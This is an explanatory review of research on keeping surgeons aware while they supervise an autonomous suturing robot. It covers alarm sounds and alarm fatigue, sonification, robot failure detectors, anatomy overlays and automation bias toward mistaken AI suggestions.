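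The difference was smaller in the 2025 online experiment by Edworthy and colleagues, which had 83 volunteers, mostly young women at a university. They learned only three alarms, and the tones they heard were variations on the general alarm, not the old melodies. While watching for repeated letters on a screen, they correctly identified an average of about 10.7 icons or 9.6 tones, apparently out of 12. They took about 2.9 seconds to respond to an icon and 3.6 seconds to a tone. Performance on the letter task did not differ significantly between icons and tones.

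Edworthy led the research behind the icons and McNeer worked with her on it, so independent tests would be welcome, but the gap between 43 and 88 per cent is too large to dismiss. Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the icons, partly because clinicians expect alarms to beep.

An icon identifies the kind of problem but not whether a value is rising or falling. Shin and colleagues tried to show the direction with the short burst of pulses that the standard pairs with each icon to indicate priority. They made the pulses rise for high blood pressure and fall for low, then compared their existing design with a version that used richer harmonies and sliding notes. Twenty-six clinicians and 19 students identified the alarms while fitting pegs into a board. Their accuracy was 80 per cent with the existing design and 90 per cent with the richer sounds. They recognised falling pressure less often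 than rising pressure (81 per cent compared with 89), which is a concern because low blood pressure can be a sign of bleeding.

The response times in these experiments include choosing an answer on a screen, so they overstate how long recognition takes. Even so, clinicians in the study by Shin and colleagues took 5.4 seconds on average, and the surgeon has only 5 seconds to stop a drifting needle. A manufacturer should probably reserve one unmistakable sound for "stop the needle now", so that the surgeon can press the pedal without first working out which alarm she has heard.

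### Why people stop answering alarms

Alarm fatigue is when people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that were false or needed no action. It can develop even with a good detector, because serious faults are so rare that most alarms can still be false.

Suppose software checks the suturing robot's aim before every stitch, and the aim is wrong in 1 of 200 checks. Most of these errors are minor, and the surgeon can correct them. The detector catches 95 per cent of all errors but also sounds an alarm on 5 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. With 20 stitches in each join, 1,000 operations would involve 20,000 checks.

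- The aim is wrong in 100 checks. The detector sounds for 95 of them and misses 5.
- The aim is right in 19,900 checks. The detector sounds for 995 of them.
- The surgeons therefore hear 1,090 alarms, of which 95 are true.

*share of alarms that are true = 95 ÷ (95 + 995) = 8.7 per cent*

About ten out of every eleven alarms are false, although the detector is right 95 per cent of the time. The robot's aim is good in 199 of every 200 checks, so even a small error rate on those checks produces far more alarms than the faults do. Improving the robot's aim would make each alarm less likely to be true. If the aim were wrong half as often, only about 4.5 per cent of alarms would be true.

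The dangerous fault in the earlier examples occurred once in 1,000 operations. If the same detector were used only for that fault, about one alarm in 1,000 would be true. A surgeon who did 200 operations a year would hear roughly 200 false alarms a year.

#### What a stricter threshold gains and costs

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the detector wait for stronger evidence, but it will then miss more faults. The table shows this trade-off for the same 20,000 checks. It assumes the detector's readings form two bell curves of equal width, one for good checks and one for bad.

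| False-alarm rate on good checks | Faults that trigger an alarm, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Faults answered if people match their responses to that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 8.7% | 8 |
| 1% | 83 | 199 | 29% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 58 | 20 | 74% | 43 |

The last column uses a finding by Bliss and colleagues, cited by Sanderson, that people answer an alarm about as often as it is reliable. If they answer 8.7 per cent of alarms and can't tell the true ones from the false, they respond to 8 of the 95 faults the detector caught. The strictest detector in the table misses 42 faults, but people would respond to five times as many faults with it as with the most sensitive detector. Making the threshold even stricter would eventually reduce the number of faults people respond to, because there would be too few alarms to answer.

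Surgeons might not behave like this. If a surgeon could tell at a glance whether an alarm was true, she might check every one, and the most sensitive detector would then be the best, with 95 faults answered. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how much work each alarm creates. If the sound came with a mark on the doubtful part of the edge, checking it would take her a second or so, but she would soon stop checking if each alarm sent her searching through a status panel. Better software for deciding when to warn could also improve the trade-off.

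False-alarm rates measured in hospitals can be about as bad as in the example. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care units at a US hospital and found that 88.8 per cent were false. Rates differ between monitors and types of alarm, so the manufacturer of a suturing robot would have to measure the rate for its own alarms.

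Some true alarms also need no urgent action, such as one for a loose sensor. In a 2017 survey cited in *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*, about 40 per cent of incidents and near-misses involving alarm problems happened even though the alarm had sounded. The survey does not establish how many were due to alarm fatigue, since staff may also have failed to hear the alarm or mistaken it for another.

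Some researchers recommend making alarms for urgent problems sound more urgent, so that they attract attention even when someone is busy. Sanderson doubted that this would help much if the alarms were often false. Urgency also depends on the circumstances, which an experienced clinician can judge better once she knows what the alarm is for.

### Spoken messages from robots

Listeners don't have to learn a code to understand speech, and it can convey the second and third levels of awareness directly. "Edge hidden, using old position" would give the surgeon the reason for a drop in confidence. But she would need a couple of seconds to hear it, and it could drown out a colleague. Robotic surgery teams already rely heavily on speech, and a talking robot would add more.

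Very short messages seem to work best. In *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell, 2022), 13 people at a university supervised five simulated farm robots while doing a word-search puzzle. When a robot got stuck, the participant had to find out which one and why, then speak the right command. Each person tried four versions of the system. The ease scores are out of 7.

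| How the system reported a fault | Example | How easy it was to diagnose and fix faults | Puzzle words found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | "Error at red" | 6.5 | 1.73 |
| Full sentences | "There is an error at the red robot" | 5.9 | 1.56 |
| Coded sounds | A siren for the red robot, a violin for the purple one | 5.5 | 1.49 |
| No sound | Symbols on the screen only | 3.9 | 1.44 |

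People liked the short phrases best and found silence the hardest to work with. They tried to interrupt the full sentences, and the system then failed to register what they had said. With the coded sounds, they kept looking at a printed list until they had learned the meanings, although the sounds were meant to free their eyes. The differences in puzzle scores could easily have been due to chance, and with 13 participants the experiment could not show whether sound helped people get more done.

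#### The hospital cart

*Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) tested speech, lights and sounds in a more realistic clinical setting. The researchers fitted a crash cart, which holds drawers of emergency supplies, with a loudspeaker and strips of lights. Teams of three or four people practised resuscitating a dummy patient while the cart helped them find supplies and reminded them when to give medication. A researcher stood behind the cart and chose each message from a tablet, so the cart was not autonomous.

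The cart hindered people mainly in the early trials, which had 19 participants. Participants did not understand what its alert sounds recommended, although they thought sounds might help with quick, repetitive tasks such as chest compressions. Spoken directions such as "Kindly open drawer 1" were too long, and people often rummaged through the drawers while waiting for the cart to finish speaking. The researchers dropped the alert sounds, shortened the directions to "Drawer 1" and put numbers on the drawers.

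In the main study, 84 people took part in 26 sessions and tried three versions of the cart in random order. One used lights to point out drawers and speech for medication reminders, another did the reverse, and the third gave no help. People reported the lowest workload with spoken drawer numbers and flashing lights as reminders, and rated this version the most useful and easiest to use. The opposite combination came second, and neither was worse than no help.

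A spoken drawer number probably worked well because the person searching could act on it without first spotting a light. Only people facing the cart can see its lights, so a team with nobody near it could miss a reminder. However, Tanjim and colleagues warned that more speech in a small, loud room could add to alarm fatigue.

The study reports how people felt, but not whether teams found supplies faster or gave medication on time. People may naturally prefer a cart that helps to one that does nothing. Only 39 of the 84 participants had a clinical background, and 33 of those had no more than six months' experience. A real cart would also have to work out when to speak, whereas the researcher could follow the team's conversation and choose a suitable moment.

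For a surgical robot, the early trials are perhaps more useful than the main study. They suggest that designers should test a sound with its users before building it into a product, and that a surgeon may start to act before a long message ends. If the important word comes last, as in "Please be aware that the cut edge is hidden", the surgeon may hear it too late.

### Sonification

An alarm is silent until a value crosses a limit, whereas sonification plays continuously, so the listener can notice a value drifting before it becomes dangerous. If the sound stops, the listener also knows that the monitoring has stopped, whereas a broken alarm is as silent as a working one that hasn't been triggered.

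Operating rooms already use continuous sound very successfully in the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. It beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch of the beeps drops as the oxygen level drops. An anaesthetist can therefore follow both heart rate and oxygen level while placing a line or talking to the surgeon. According to Sanderson, Craven and McIndoe (1999) found that anaesthetists noticed a fall in oxygen significantly faster when the pitch varied than when it stayed the same.

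The tone conveys a change better than an exact value. Morris and Mohacsi (2005) found that anaesthetists judging by pitch consistently overestimated the oxygen level and underestimated how far it had changed. Both errors make the patient seem healthier than they are. Researchers have since helped listeners distinguish the levels by making the tone brighter and adding tremolo, a rapid wavering in loudness.

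#### Breathing by ear

Marcus Watson and Penelope Sanderson extended the idea to breathing. A higher note sounded as the patient breathed in and a lower one as they breathed out, so the rhythm gave the breathing rate. The pitch of both notes followed the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, and their loudness followed the flow of air. Together with the pulse oximeter's beeps, these notes let a listener monitor five vital signs without a screen.

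Watson and Sanderson (2004) asked anaesthetists to judge a simulated patient's condition while doing arithmetic. With sound alone, they judged the patient as accurately as with a visual display and did better at the arithmetic. The sound preserved their awareness and freed attention for the other task. A comparison group of information technology postgraduates seemed to have to sacrifice one task for the other.

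Forty students with no clinical experience and about an hour's practice did less well in a later experiment. They did sums on a laptop with a patient monitor behind them, so those who needed the screen had to turn round. Students who heard the breathing measures worked faster, but their answers about the patient were less accurate than those of students who could see the measures. Seagull and colleagues (2001) also found that people detected changes faster with a visual display but did a second task better with sound.

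This is probably because anaesthetists already know what breathing patterns mean and have spent years listening to the pulse oximeter. A surgeon would have no such experience with a new sound that indicated how old the robot's last measurement was. She might do as badly as the students at first, and a short training course might not be enough. The sound would also have to differ clearly from that of the pulse oximeter, whose falling pitch already means that the patient is losing oxygen.

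#### Sound for guiding an instrument

Matinfar, Salehi and colleagues (2023), in *Sonification as a reliable alternative to conventional visual surgical navigation*, also used sound to guide 17 surgeons as they drilled screw holes in model spines. A camera system tracked the drill and compared its position with a planned path. The sound guided the surgeon first to the right point on the bone, then to the right angle. In other trials, the same surgeons used images on a screen. They drilled about 167 measured holes with each method.

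| Measure | Screen | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the planned entry point | 1.67 mm | 1.96 mm |
| Average error in the angle | 1.78° | 1.69° |
| Average time to line up the drill | 33.5 s | 44.1 s |
| Surgeons who found it better for locating the entry point, out of 14 | 10 | 3 |

Matinfar and colleagues concluded that surgeons were as accurate with sound as with the screen, which is a fair conclusion for the angle but less certain for the entry point. They found no significant difference between the methods among experienced surgeons, but did not report such a result for assistant surgeons' entry points, which suggests that the assistants were less accurate with sound. They also calculated the smallest margin within which they could call the two methods equivalent, 0.46 mm for the entry point, instead of deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter.

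Drilling each hole took about 10 seconds longer with sound. Experienced surgeons were 7 seconds faster on their second attempt at the same level of the spine, but the assistants did not improve, perhaps because the drilling took more of their attention. Fourteen surgeons answered a workload questionnaire, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the methods. Twelve of them wanted a future system to combine sound and images.

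*Interactive Shape Sonification for Tumor Localization in Breast Cancer Surgery* (2023) cites three earlier studies, one of them by Matinfar's group, which found that sound conveyed a tool's position and angle as effectively as images did. The studies covered placing screws in the spine, positioning a magnetic coil on the head, and precision tasks such as placing a needle in the eye.

These surgeons held the instrument themselves, so they could move it, hear the sound change and correct the movement at once. A supervisor cannot do this because the robot makes the movements. She has to notice a change in a sound that may have been steady for half an hour, which is closer to the long monitoring tasks that people do badly.

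The sound also depends on the same tracking as the screen, so it would not reveal a registration error. For a suturing robot, a tone that followed the distance between the needle and the planned line would mislead if blood had hidden the real edge. A tone that followed the age of the last measurement would be more useful, because it would change as soon as the robot stopped detecting the tissue.

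#### Listening to a team of robots

The research closest to a supervisor's work comes from the nuclear industry. In *The Ballad of the Bots*, Simmons, Bremner and colleagues (2024) put 50 people in a virtual reality simulation of a nuclear site, where four robots explored a room by themselves. Participants labelled dangerous objects and redirected the robots when necessary. They could learn live levels of radiation, heat and flammable gas only by listening.

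Half of the participants heard sounds that resembled the hazards, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter for radiation and a rush of air for gas. The other half heard conventional signals, such as a tone whose pitch rose with radiation. The researchers expected the natural sounds to be easier, but people who heard them reported a higher mental workload (69 out of 100, compared with 54), although overall workload did not differ significantly. They also found the alarms more annoying.

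This is compatible with the success of auditory icons, because the two kinds of sound convey different information. An alarm icon only has to identify a problem, which a heartbeat does well. A continuous sound also has to show how much of something there is, and a rush of air has no obvious scale. In a separate online test, people were worse at finding the highest gas level from the natural sound than from several of the other sounds. However, six of the 15 people who commented on the conventional set had trouble telling the hazards apart.

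Simmons and colleagues also found that continuous sounds from four robots quickly became congested and stressful, so they let participants hear continuous sound from only one robot at a time and used short notifications and alarms for the others. Sound therefore did not remove the need to divide attention between robots, and a surgeon supervising four suturing robots would still have to choose which one to follow.

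Both groups had sound throughout, so the experiment could not show whether sound was better than a visual display. The researchers also gave up on measuring performance in the simulation, because people interpreted the task too differently.

### Sound for a supervising surgeon

No published study appears to test sound with surgeons supervising an autonomous robot. The anaesthetists were monitoring a patient, the surgeons in the navigation study were drilling by hand, and the people who supervised robots were not surgeons. Together, these experiments make it plausible that a sound could help a supervising surgeon notice a problem while she looks at something else, but they don't establish that she would understand the problem sooner or stop the robot's needle in time.

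A manufacturer could test how well surgeons notice a fault with a silent display, a threshold alarm or a continuous tone. The surgeons would supervise a simulated join, and blood would cover the edge partway through. The testers should include false alarms at a realistic rate, because any alarm looks good if it is always right. They should also leave the sound unchanged during one fault, to see whether surgeons who have come to rely on it still watch the needle.

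Surgeons would have to accept the sound as well. In *Surgeons’ Perceptions on the Utility of a Conceptual Novel Force Sensor*, Mühlenbeck, Opie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners in Germany and the United Kingdom, including surgeons, dentists, obstetricians and anaesthetists. The participants watched a video of a glove that measures how hard its wearer presses, and discussed how it should give feedback. The study involved no robot, but it raises much the same question of how a busy surgeon can receive information.

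Most of those who discussed visual feedback worried that it would draw their eyes away from the operation. Many suggested sound instead because it catches attention quickly. Others thought their workplaces were already too noisy, or that a sound would upset patients who were awake. One obstetrician, who tries to keep tense situations calm, said, "The last thing I want to do is make it more stressful."

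Some preferred vibration, which only the wearer would feel. One compared it to an electric toothbrush that buzzes when someone presses too hard, though another thought vibration at the fingertips might feel strange during an operation. Vibration may work better on the wrist. Sanderson cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues (2005) in which people identified more heart-rate alarms from a vibrating wristband than from sound.

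Softer alarms are another way to make sound more acceptable. Philips redesigned its patient-monitor alarms to be less harsh, especially those of low and medium priority, while keeping the high-priority ones conspicuous. In *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, 77 anaesthesia staff in Zurich rated the new sounds as more pleasant but slightly less functional. That trade-off would be reasonable for a suturing robot's reminder that the thread is running low, but not for its warning that the needle is about to reach a vessel.

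## Decision support: warnings, overlays and recommendations

Decision support is software that warns, highlights or recommends but leaves the choice to a person. For example, it sounds an alarm or marks a surgeon's screen only when its calculations indicate that she needs it. The software can draw her attention to things she would have missed, but she may also check less for herself because it is there.

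The three forms leave her different amounts of the work. These examples are invented.

| Support | Example in the bowel join | What it leaves to the surgeon | How it can raise her awareness | How it can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "Needle off the planned line" | Finding out why, and what to do | It draws her attention to a change she had missed | She takes silence to mean that all is well |
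| Highlighting | Nearby blood vessels outlined in colour | Working out what they mean for the next stitch | It helps her recognise what she is looking at | She stops examining whatever has no outline |
| Recommendation | "Move stitch 12 by 2 mm" | Accepting or rejecting it | It shows her an option she had not considered | She accepts it without working out whether it is right |

The last column describes automation bias, which includes assuming that nothing is wrong when a machine gives no warning, as well as trusting its advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that surgeons who accept one recommendation after another may stop reasoning for themselves and merely confirm what the system suggests. It proposes testing whether trainees still perform well without the guidance. The same test would suit supervisors. A manufacturer could switch off the recommendations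 for a few simulated joins and see whether surgeons still notice a badly placed stitch.

### A warning system, step by step

Warnings based on fixed limits work poorly in surgery, because a movement that is correct at one moment can be dangerous at the next. In *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019) built a monitor that accounts for this and tested it on a research robot that people steered by hand. The task, moving blocks into a container, stood in for removing damaged tissue.

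1. The monitor reads the robot's movement data, including the position of the instrument's tip and how far its grasper is open. It doesn't use the camera, so blood on the lens would not affect it.
2. From the movements, it works out which subtask the operator has reached, such as approaching the block, grabbing it, carrying it or dropping it.
3. It compares the position and the grasper's angle with limits for that subtask. The limits are the highest and lowest values from earlier runs that went well.
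4. If a value falls outside its limits, the monitor predicts a failure. In a finished product, this is where the surgeon would get a warning.

An open grasper shows why the subtask matters. It is correct above the container, but on the way there it drops the block.

The limits came from ten good runs by five people who had never used the console before. Yasar and colleagues then altered recordings of good runs to imitate faults, replayed them on the robot and used video to check whether a failure followed.

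| Planted fault | Limits | Failures predicted | False alarms when no failure followed | Average time from warning to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | As learned | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.7 s |
| Sudden jump | Loosened by one standard deviation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None predicted |
| Dropped block | As learned | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 14.4 s |
| Dropped block | Loosened by one standard deviation | 6 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 11.4 s |

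The monitor worked well for dropped blocks and gave plenty of time. For sudden jumps, it either raised false alarms in most harmless cases or missed every failure, depending on the limits. The 1.7 seconds would also have been too short for the attentive surgeon in the earlier example, who needs 2.5 seconds to understand, decide and act after detecting a fault.

The monitor was also weak at recognising the current subtask. Its timeline of subtasks overlapped with the real one by about 75 per cent, and it detected one boundary an average of 76 frames late, or about 2.5 seconds of video, during which it would have been checking the wrong limits. An autonomous robot could avoid this delay by passing its current subtask straight to the monitor, but the monitor would then repeat any mistake the robot made about which subtask it had reached.

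The experiment was small, and all its false alarms came from recordings with a planted fault, so it cannot show how often the monitor would interrupt an operation that was going well. Yasar and colleagues also left open how to convey the warnings to surgeons.

#### What newer monitors can do

Alemzadeh's group has since added video and written descriptions of typical errors, such as a needle slipping in the tissue. Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, tested a version on video of surgeons suturing in real operations. It analyzes two-second segments, taking about 36 milliseconds for each. It scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier system, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

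That is a clear improvement, but the software isn't yet usable as an alarm. It judged 62 per cent of the two-second windows correctly. About 60 per cent of the windows in that video collection contained no error, so a monitor that never gave a warning would have been right nearly as often. With a new window every 1.2 seconds, the software would make a wrong judgement about every three seconds, and surgeons would soon ignore it.

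Both of these monitors look for errors by a person who is steering. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents one for robots that have learned a task from demonstrations and carry it out alone. The software doesn't need a list of possible faults, because it learns from successful runs to predict what the camera should show a moment later, given the recent images and the robot's commands. It raises an alarm if the real image differs from the prediction by more than it ever did in 19 successful runs.

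The researchers tested the software on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The tasks were picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a tube with a real robot. With a camera mounted near the instrument's tip, the software caught 95.6 per cent of the failures and raised a false alarm in two of the successful runs. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, it caught only 46.2 per cent of the failures. With the tip camera, it caught 98.7 per cent of the failures the researchers had staged but 87.8 per cent of those the robot produced by itself, so tests that rely on staged faults may overstate how well a detector works.

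The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. With such an alarm, the attentive surgeon in the earlier example would stop the drifting needle after about 3.5 seconds instead of 4, but the surgeon who had lost track would still be about a second too late. Huang and colleagues tested the method on recordings, not with surgeons, and have not yet tried it on suturing or real tissue.

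### Highlighting anatomy

Surgeons who injure the bile duct during gallbladder removal have usually mistaken it for the duct they meant to cut. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review by Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 252 such injuries in which a visual illusion was the main cause in 97 per cent. These surgeons could see the duct (level 1 of awareness) but misunderstood what it was (level 2). An overlay that colours the ducts, or marks zones where cutting is relatively safe or dangerous, is meant to prevent this error.

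Two experiments in the review suggest that overlays can change surgeons' decisions. In a randomised pilot using videos, marking danger zones raised the share of safe cutting choices from 58 to 90 per cent. In the other experiment, overlays changed 26.9 per cent of surgeons' answers, and assessors judged 70 per cent of those changes to be safer. They did not judge the remaining changes, about 8 per cent of all answers, to be safer, so overlays can apparently influence surgeons in unhelpful ways too.

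The software's accuracy can look better than it is. In tests on new operations, one system for marking safe zones labelled 92 per cent of the image correctly but found only 52 per cent of the safe area. The first figure was high because most of the image was background, which is easy to label. Another system detected the common bile duct in 465 of the 468 video clips that showed it, but it also reported the duct in 25 of the 31 clips that did not, so a surgeon would learn very little from its highlight.

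Of the 39 systems and evaluations that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 relied only on recorded images and internal tests. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. Many of the studies also excluded cases with severe inflammation or bleeding, where the anatomy is hard to recognise and the overlay would be most useful.

#### Finding injuries that surgeons had missed

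The best evidence that highlighting helps comes from bowel surgery. Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five short videos with or without a coloured overlay. Two videos showed an injury to a ureter (the tube that carries urine from the kidney), one showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed no injury. The viewers clicked when they thought an injury had occurred, and could not rewind.

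| Video | Measure | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter injury, routine operation | Identified the injury | 22.7% | 40.0% |
| | Identified it as it happened | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter injury, difficult operation | Identified the injury | 28.0% | 50.7% |
| | Identified it as it happened | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas injury | Identified the injury | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| | Identified it as it happened | 32.0% | 32.0% |
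| No injury, near the ureter | Correctly reported none | 90.7% | 88.0% |
| No injury, near the pancreas | Correctly reported none | 80.0% | 88.0% |

The overlay clearly helped surgeons recognise the ureter injuries. It did not significantly increase reports of injuries that weren't there, and the difference for the pancreas could also be due to chance. Even with the overlay, about half or more of the surgeons missed each ureter injury, and four out of five failed to spot it during the 10 to 18 seconds it lasted, although they were watching for injuries and had no instruments to handle.

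Ryu and colleagues did not include deliberately wrong highlights, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the overlay colours the wrong structure. One of the researchers was affiliated with Anaut, which makes the overlay software.

### When surgeons judge wrong recommendations

A surgeon can only accept or reject a recommendation, so her ability to recognise a wrong one is the only safeguard. Morais, Filicori and colleagues (*Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026) measured that ability in 19 surgeons, using 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations with mock AI overlays suggesting where to cut.

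STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6 per cent) and 76.9 per cent of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4 per cent of their decisions were right. These percentages imply about 160 correct suggestions, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons.

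#### How well the surgeons told right from wrong

A high rate of accepting wrong advice could mean that the surgeons cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones, or that they can but are too ready to say yes. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two causes.

The theory assumes that each suggestion looks more or less right to the surgeon, and that she accepts it if it looks right enough. Correct suggestions look better on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written d′. To calculate it, the function z converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve:

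*d′ = z(share of correct suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)*

*d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47*

A d′ of 0 would mean that surgeons could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. A d′ of 0.47 indicates weak discrimination. A surgeon who saw one correct and one wrong suggestion side by side would pick the correct one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

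The surgeons' readiness to say yes is the other half of the result:

*c = −(0.74 + 0.27) ÷ 2 = −0.50*

A c of 0 would mean no bias towards accepting or rejecting suggestions, and a negative c means a bias towards accepting them. Some bias towards accepting was reasonable, since most of the suggestions were correct.

Telling surgeons to be more sceptical would change c but not d′. The table compares the effect of that instruction with the effect of a display that raised d′ to 2.

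| Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions accepted if d′ is 0.47 | Correct suggestions accepted if d′ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (as in the experiment) | 77% | 99% |
| 50% | 68% | 98% |
| 75% | 42% | 91% |
| 90% | 21% | 76% |

If these surgeons relied only on being more sceptical, they would have to reject about four out of five correct suggestions to catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones, which would make the software useless to them. They need better evidence for judging a suggestion.

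#### How far the result applies

The value of 0.47 is imprecise. The plausible range would be about 0.1 to 0.8 if every decision were independent, but it is wider because each surgeon made several decisions. Pooling the surgeons' answers can also understate how well individuals discriminate if some accept nearly everything and others are selective.

A surgeon might well do better in an operation than the volunteers did with still frames, because she could pull on the tissue, move the camera or dissect a little further before deciding. She would also have more at stake, but she would have less time and other things to attend to.

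The mock AI was wrong in about 31 per cent of cases. Users would soon stop trusting a real product that erred this often, while a far more reliable one could make them complacent. The acceptance rates also don't distinguish surgeons who deferred to the overlay from those who would have chosen the same wrong place without it.

Even so, a manufacturer shouldn't assume that surgeons will reject bad advice. They rejected 39 per cent of it here, close to the 40 per cent that the inattentive surgeons caught in the earlier invented example.

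### Automation bias in other clinical work

Experiments have found the same bias in radiologists and pathologists, and help show whether experience protects against it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

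A missing warning can mislead people as much as bad advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI failed to mark some cancers. The typical reader found 71 per cent of cancers under normal conditions but 39 per cent when the AI had missed them. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so the missing mark seems to have impaired perception itself. A surgeon might likewise look less closely at the stitch if the robot had given no warning.

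*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias, 7 per cent, among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support. That rate is hard to compare with the surgeons' 60.6 per cent because it counts only cases where wrong advice overturned an expert's previously correct judgement. Overall, the AI improved the experts' performance. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

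### Remedies, including some that failed

Training is the most obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. In an experiment described by the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 doctors completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors. They then worked through six diagnostic cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases, and these doctors still tended to follow the wrong advice. The training may have helped, since the experiment included no untrained doctors for comparison, but much of the problem remained.

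Seeing the results of bad advice also did not stop many people from following it. The Russian news report *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026) describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors treated imaginary patients with a new drug, after an AI had classified each patient as more or less likely to respond. They learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the classification was wrong, but many kept following it. In one experiment, they also failed to recognise that the drug had no effect. A surgeon gets much slower feedback, because a leak may appear days after the robot placed the stitch.

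#### Explanations

An explanation should help a surgeon find the flaw in a recommendation, but it can also make the recommendation more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with the same kind of advice plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. According to the report, the AI could mislead its users and make an error more persuasive. This warning is tentative because the study had only six readers and they always saw the heatmaps last.

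Fluent reasoning can have a similar effect. Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery problems, then showed them answers written by experts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that the surgeons changed only 2.59 per cent of their ratings from unfavourable to favourable, but 7.57 per cent the other way, because they had been accepting reasoning that was plausible but wrong.

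The same result suggests that an independent answer might help, because the surgeons noticed the errors once they had one to compare with the machine's. For the suturing robot, this would be a second measurement of the cut edge from a different sensor, shown beside the first. The robot's explanation of its recommendation cannot serve this purpose, because it may rest on the same faulty measurement.

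#### Showing uncertainty

Displaying uncertainty had mixed results in the earlier experiments with students and pilots. The format also matters, because a probability given to two decimal places can look more exact than the data behind it. Cosma and colleagues recommend that software distinguish structures visible in the image from those it has inferred, and withhold its output when the image is too poor.

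Withholding an overlay also carries a risk. Cosma and colleagues want surgeons to fall back on their usual judgement when an overlay disappears, but the mammography readers looked less carefully where the AI had marked nothing. A message such as "cannot assess this area", placed on the tissue concerned, would be safer than just removing the overlay.

#### Asking for the surgeon's judgement first

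If the surgeon has to mark where she would place a stitch before the software shows its suggestion, she has to examine the tissue, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. This idea is sensible but has little evidence behind it. In Aubreville's study, pathologists made judgements both independently and with assistance, but the purpose was to measure the bias, and no group used a different order for comparison. The method appears not to have been trialled with surgeons supervising a robot.

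At 10 seconds a stitch, it would also add more than three minutes to a join of 20 stitches. A manufacturer might limit the question to choices that are hard to undo or where the robot's confidence has dropped.

#### Timing the prompt

Cosma and colleagues suggest that a brief prompt at a decision point may be easier to use than a constant colour overlay on the image. In gallbladder surgery, the prompt would appear just before the surgeon clips or cuts a duct. With the suturing robot, it would appear before the needle touches the tissue, because a warning halfway through a bad stitch may come too late to help, even if it is correct.

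The reviewers also advise against any message that seems to give permission to proceed. A prompt to check the exposure again leaves the judgement with the surgeon, whereas "safe to cut" invites her to let the system decide. These recommendations would need testing with both correct and incorrect prompts.

### An event feed for the whole team

Decision support can be useful without giving advice. During heart surgery, perfusionists run the machine that does the work of the patient's heart and lungs. Much like a robot's supervisor, they spend hours watching both the machine and the patient, and they depend on knowing what the surgeon is doing. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists to design a display, as reported in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*.

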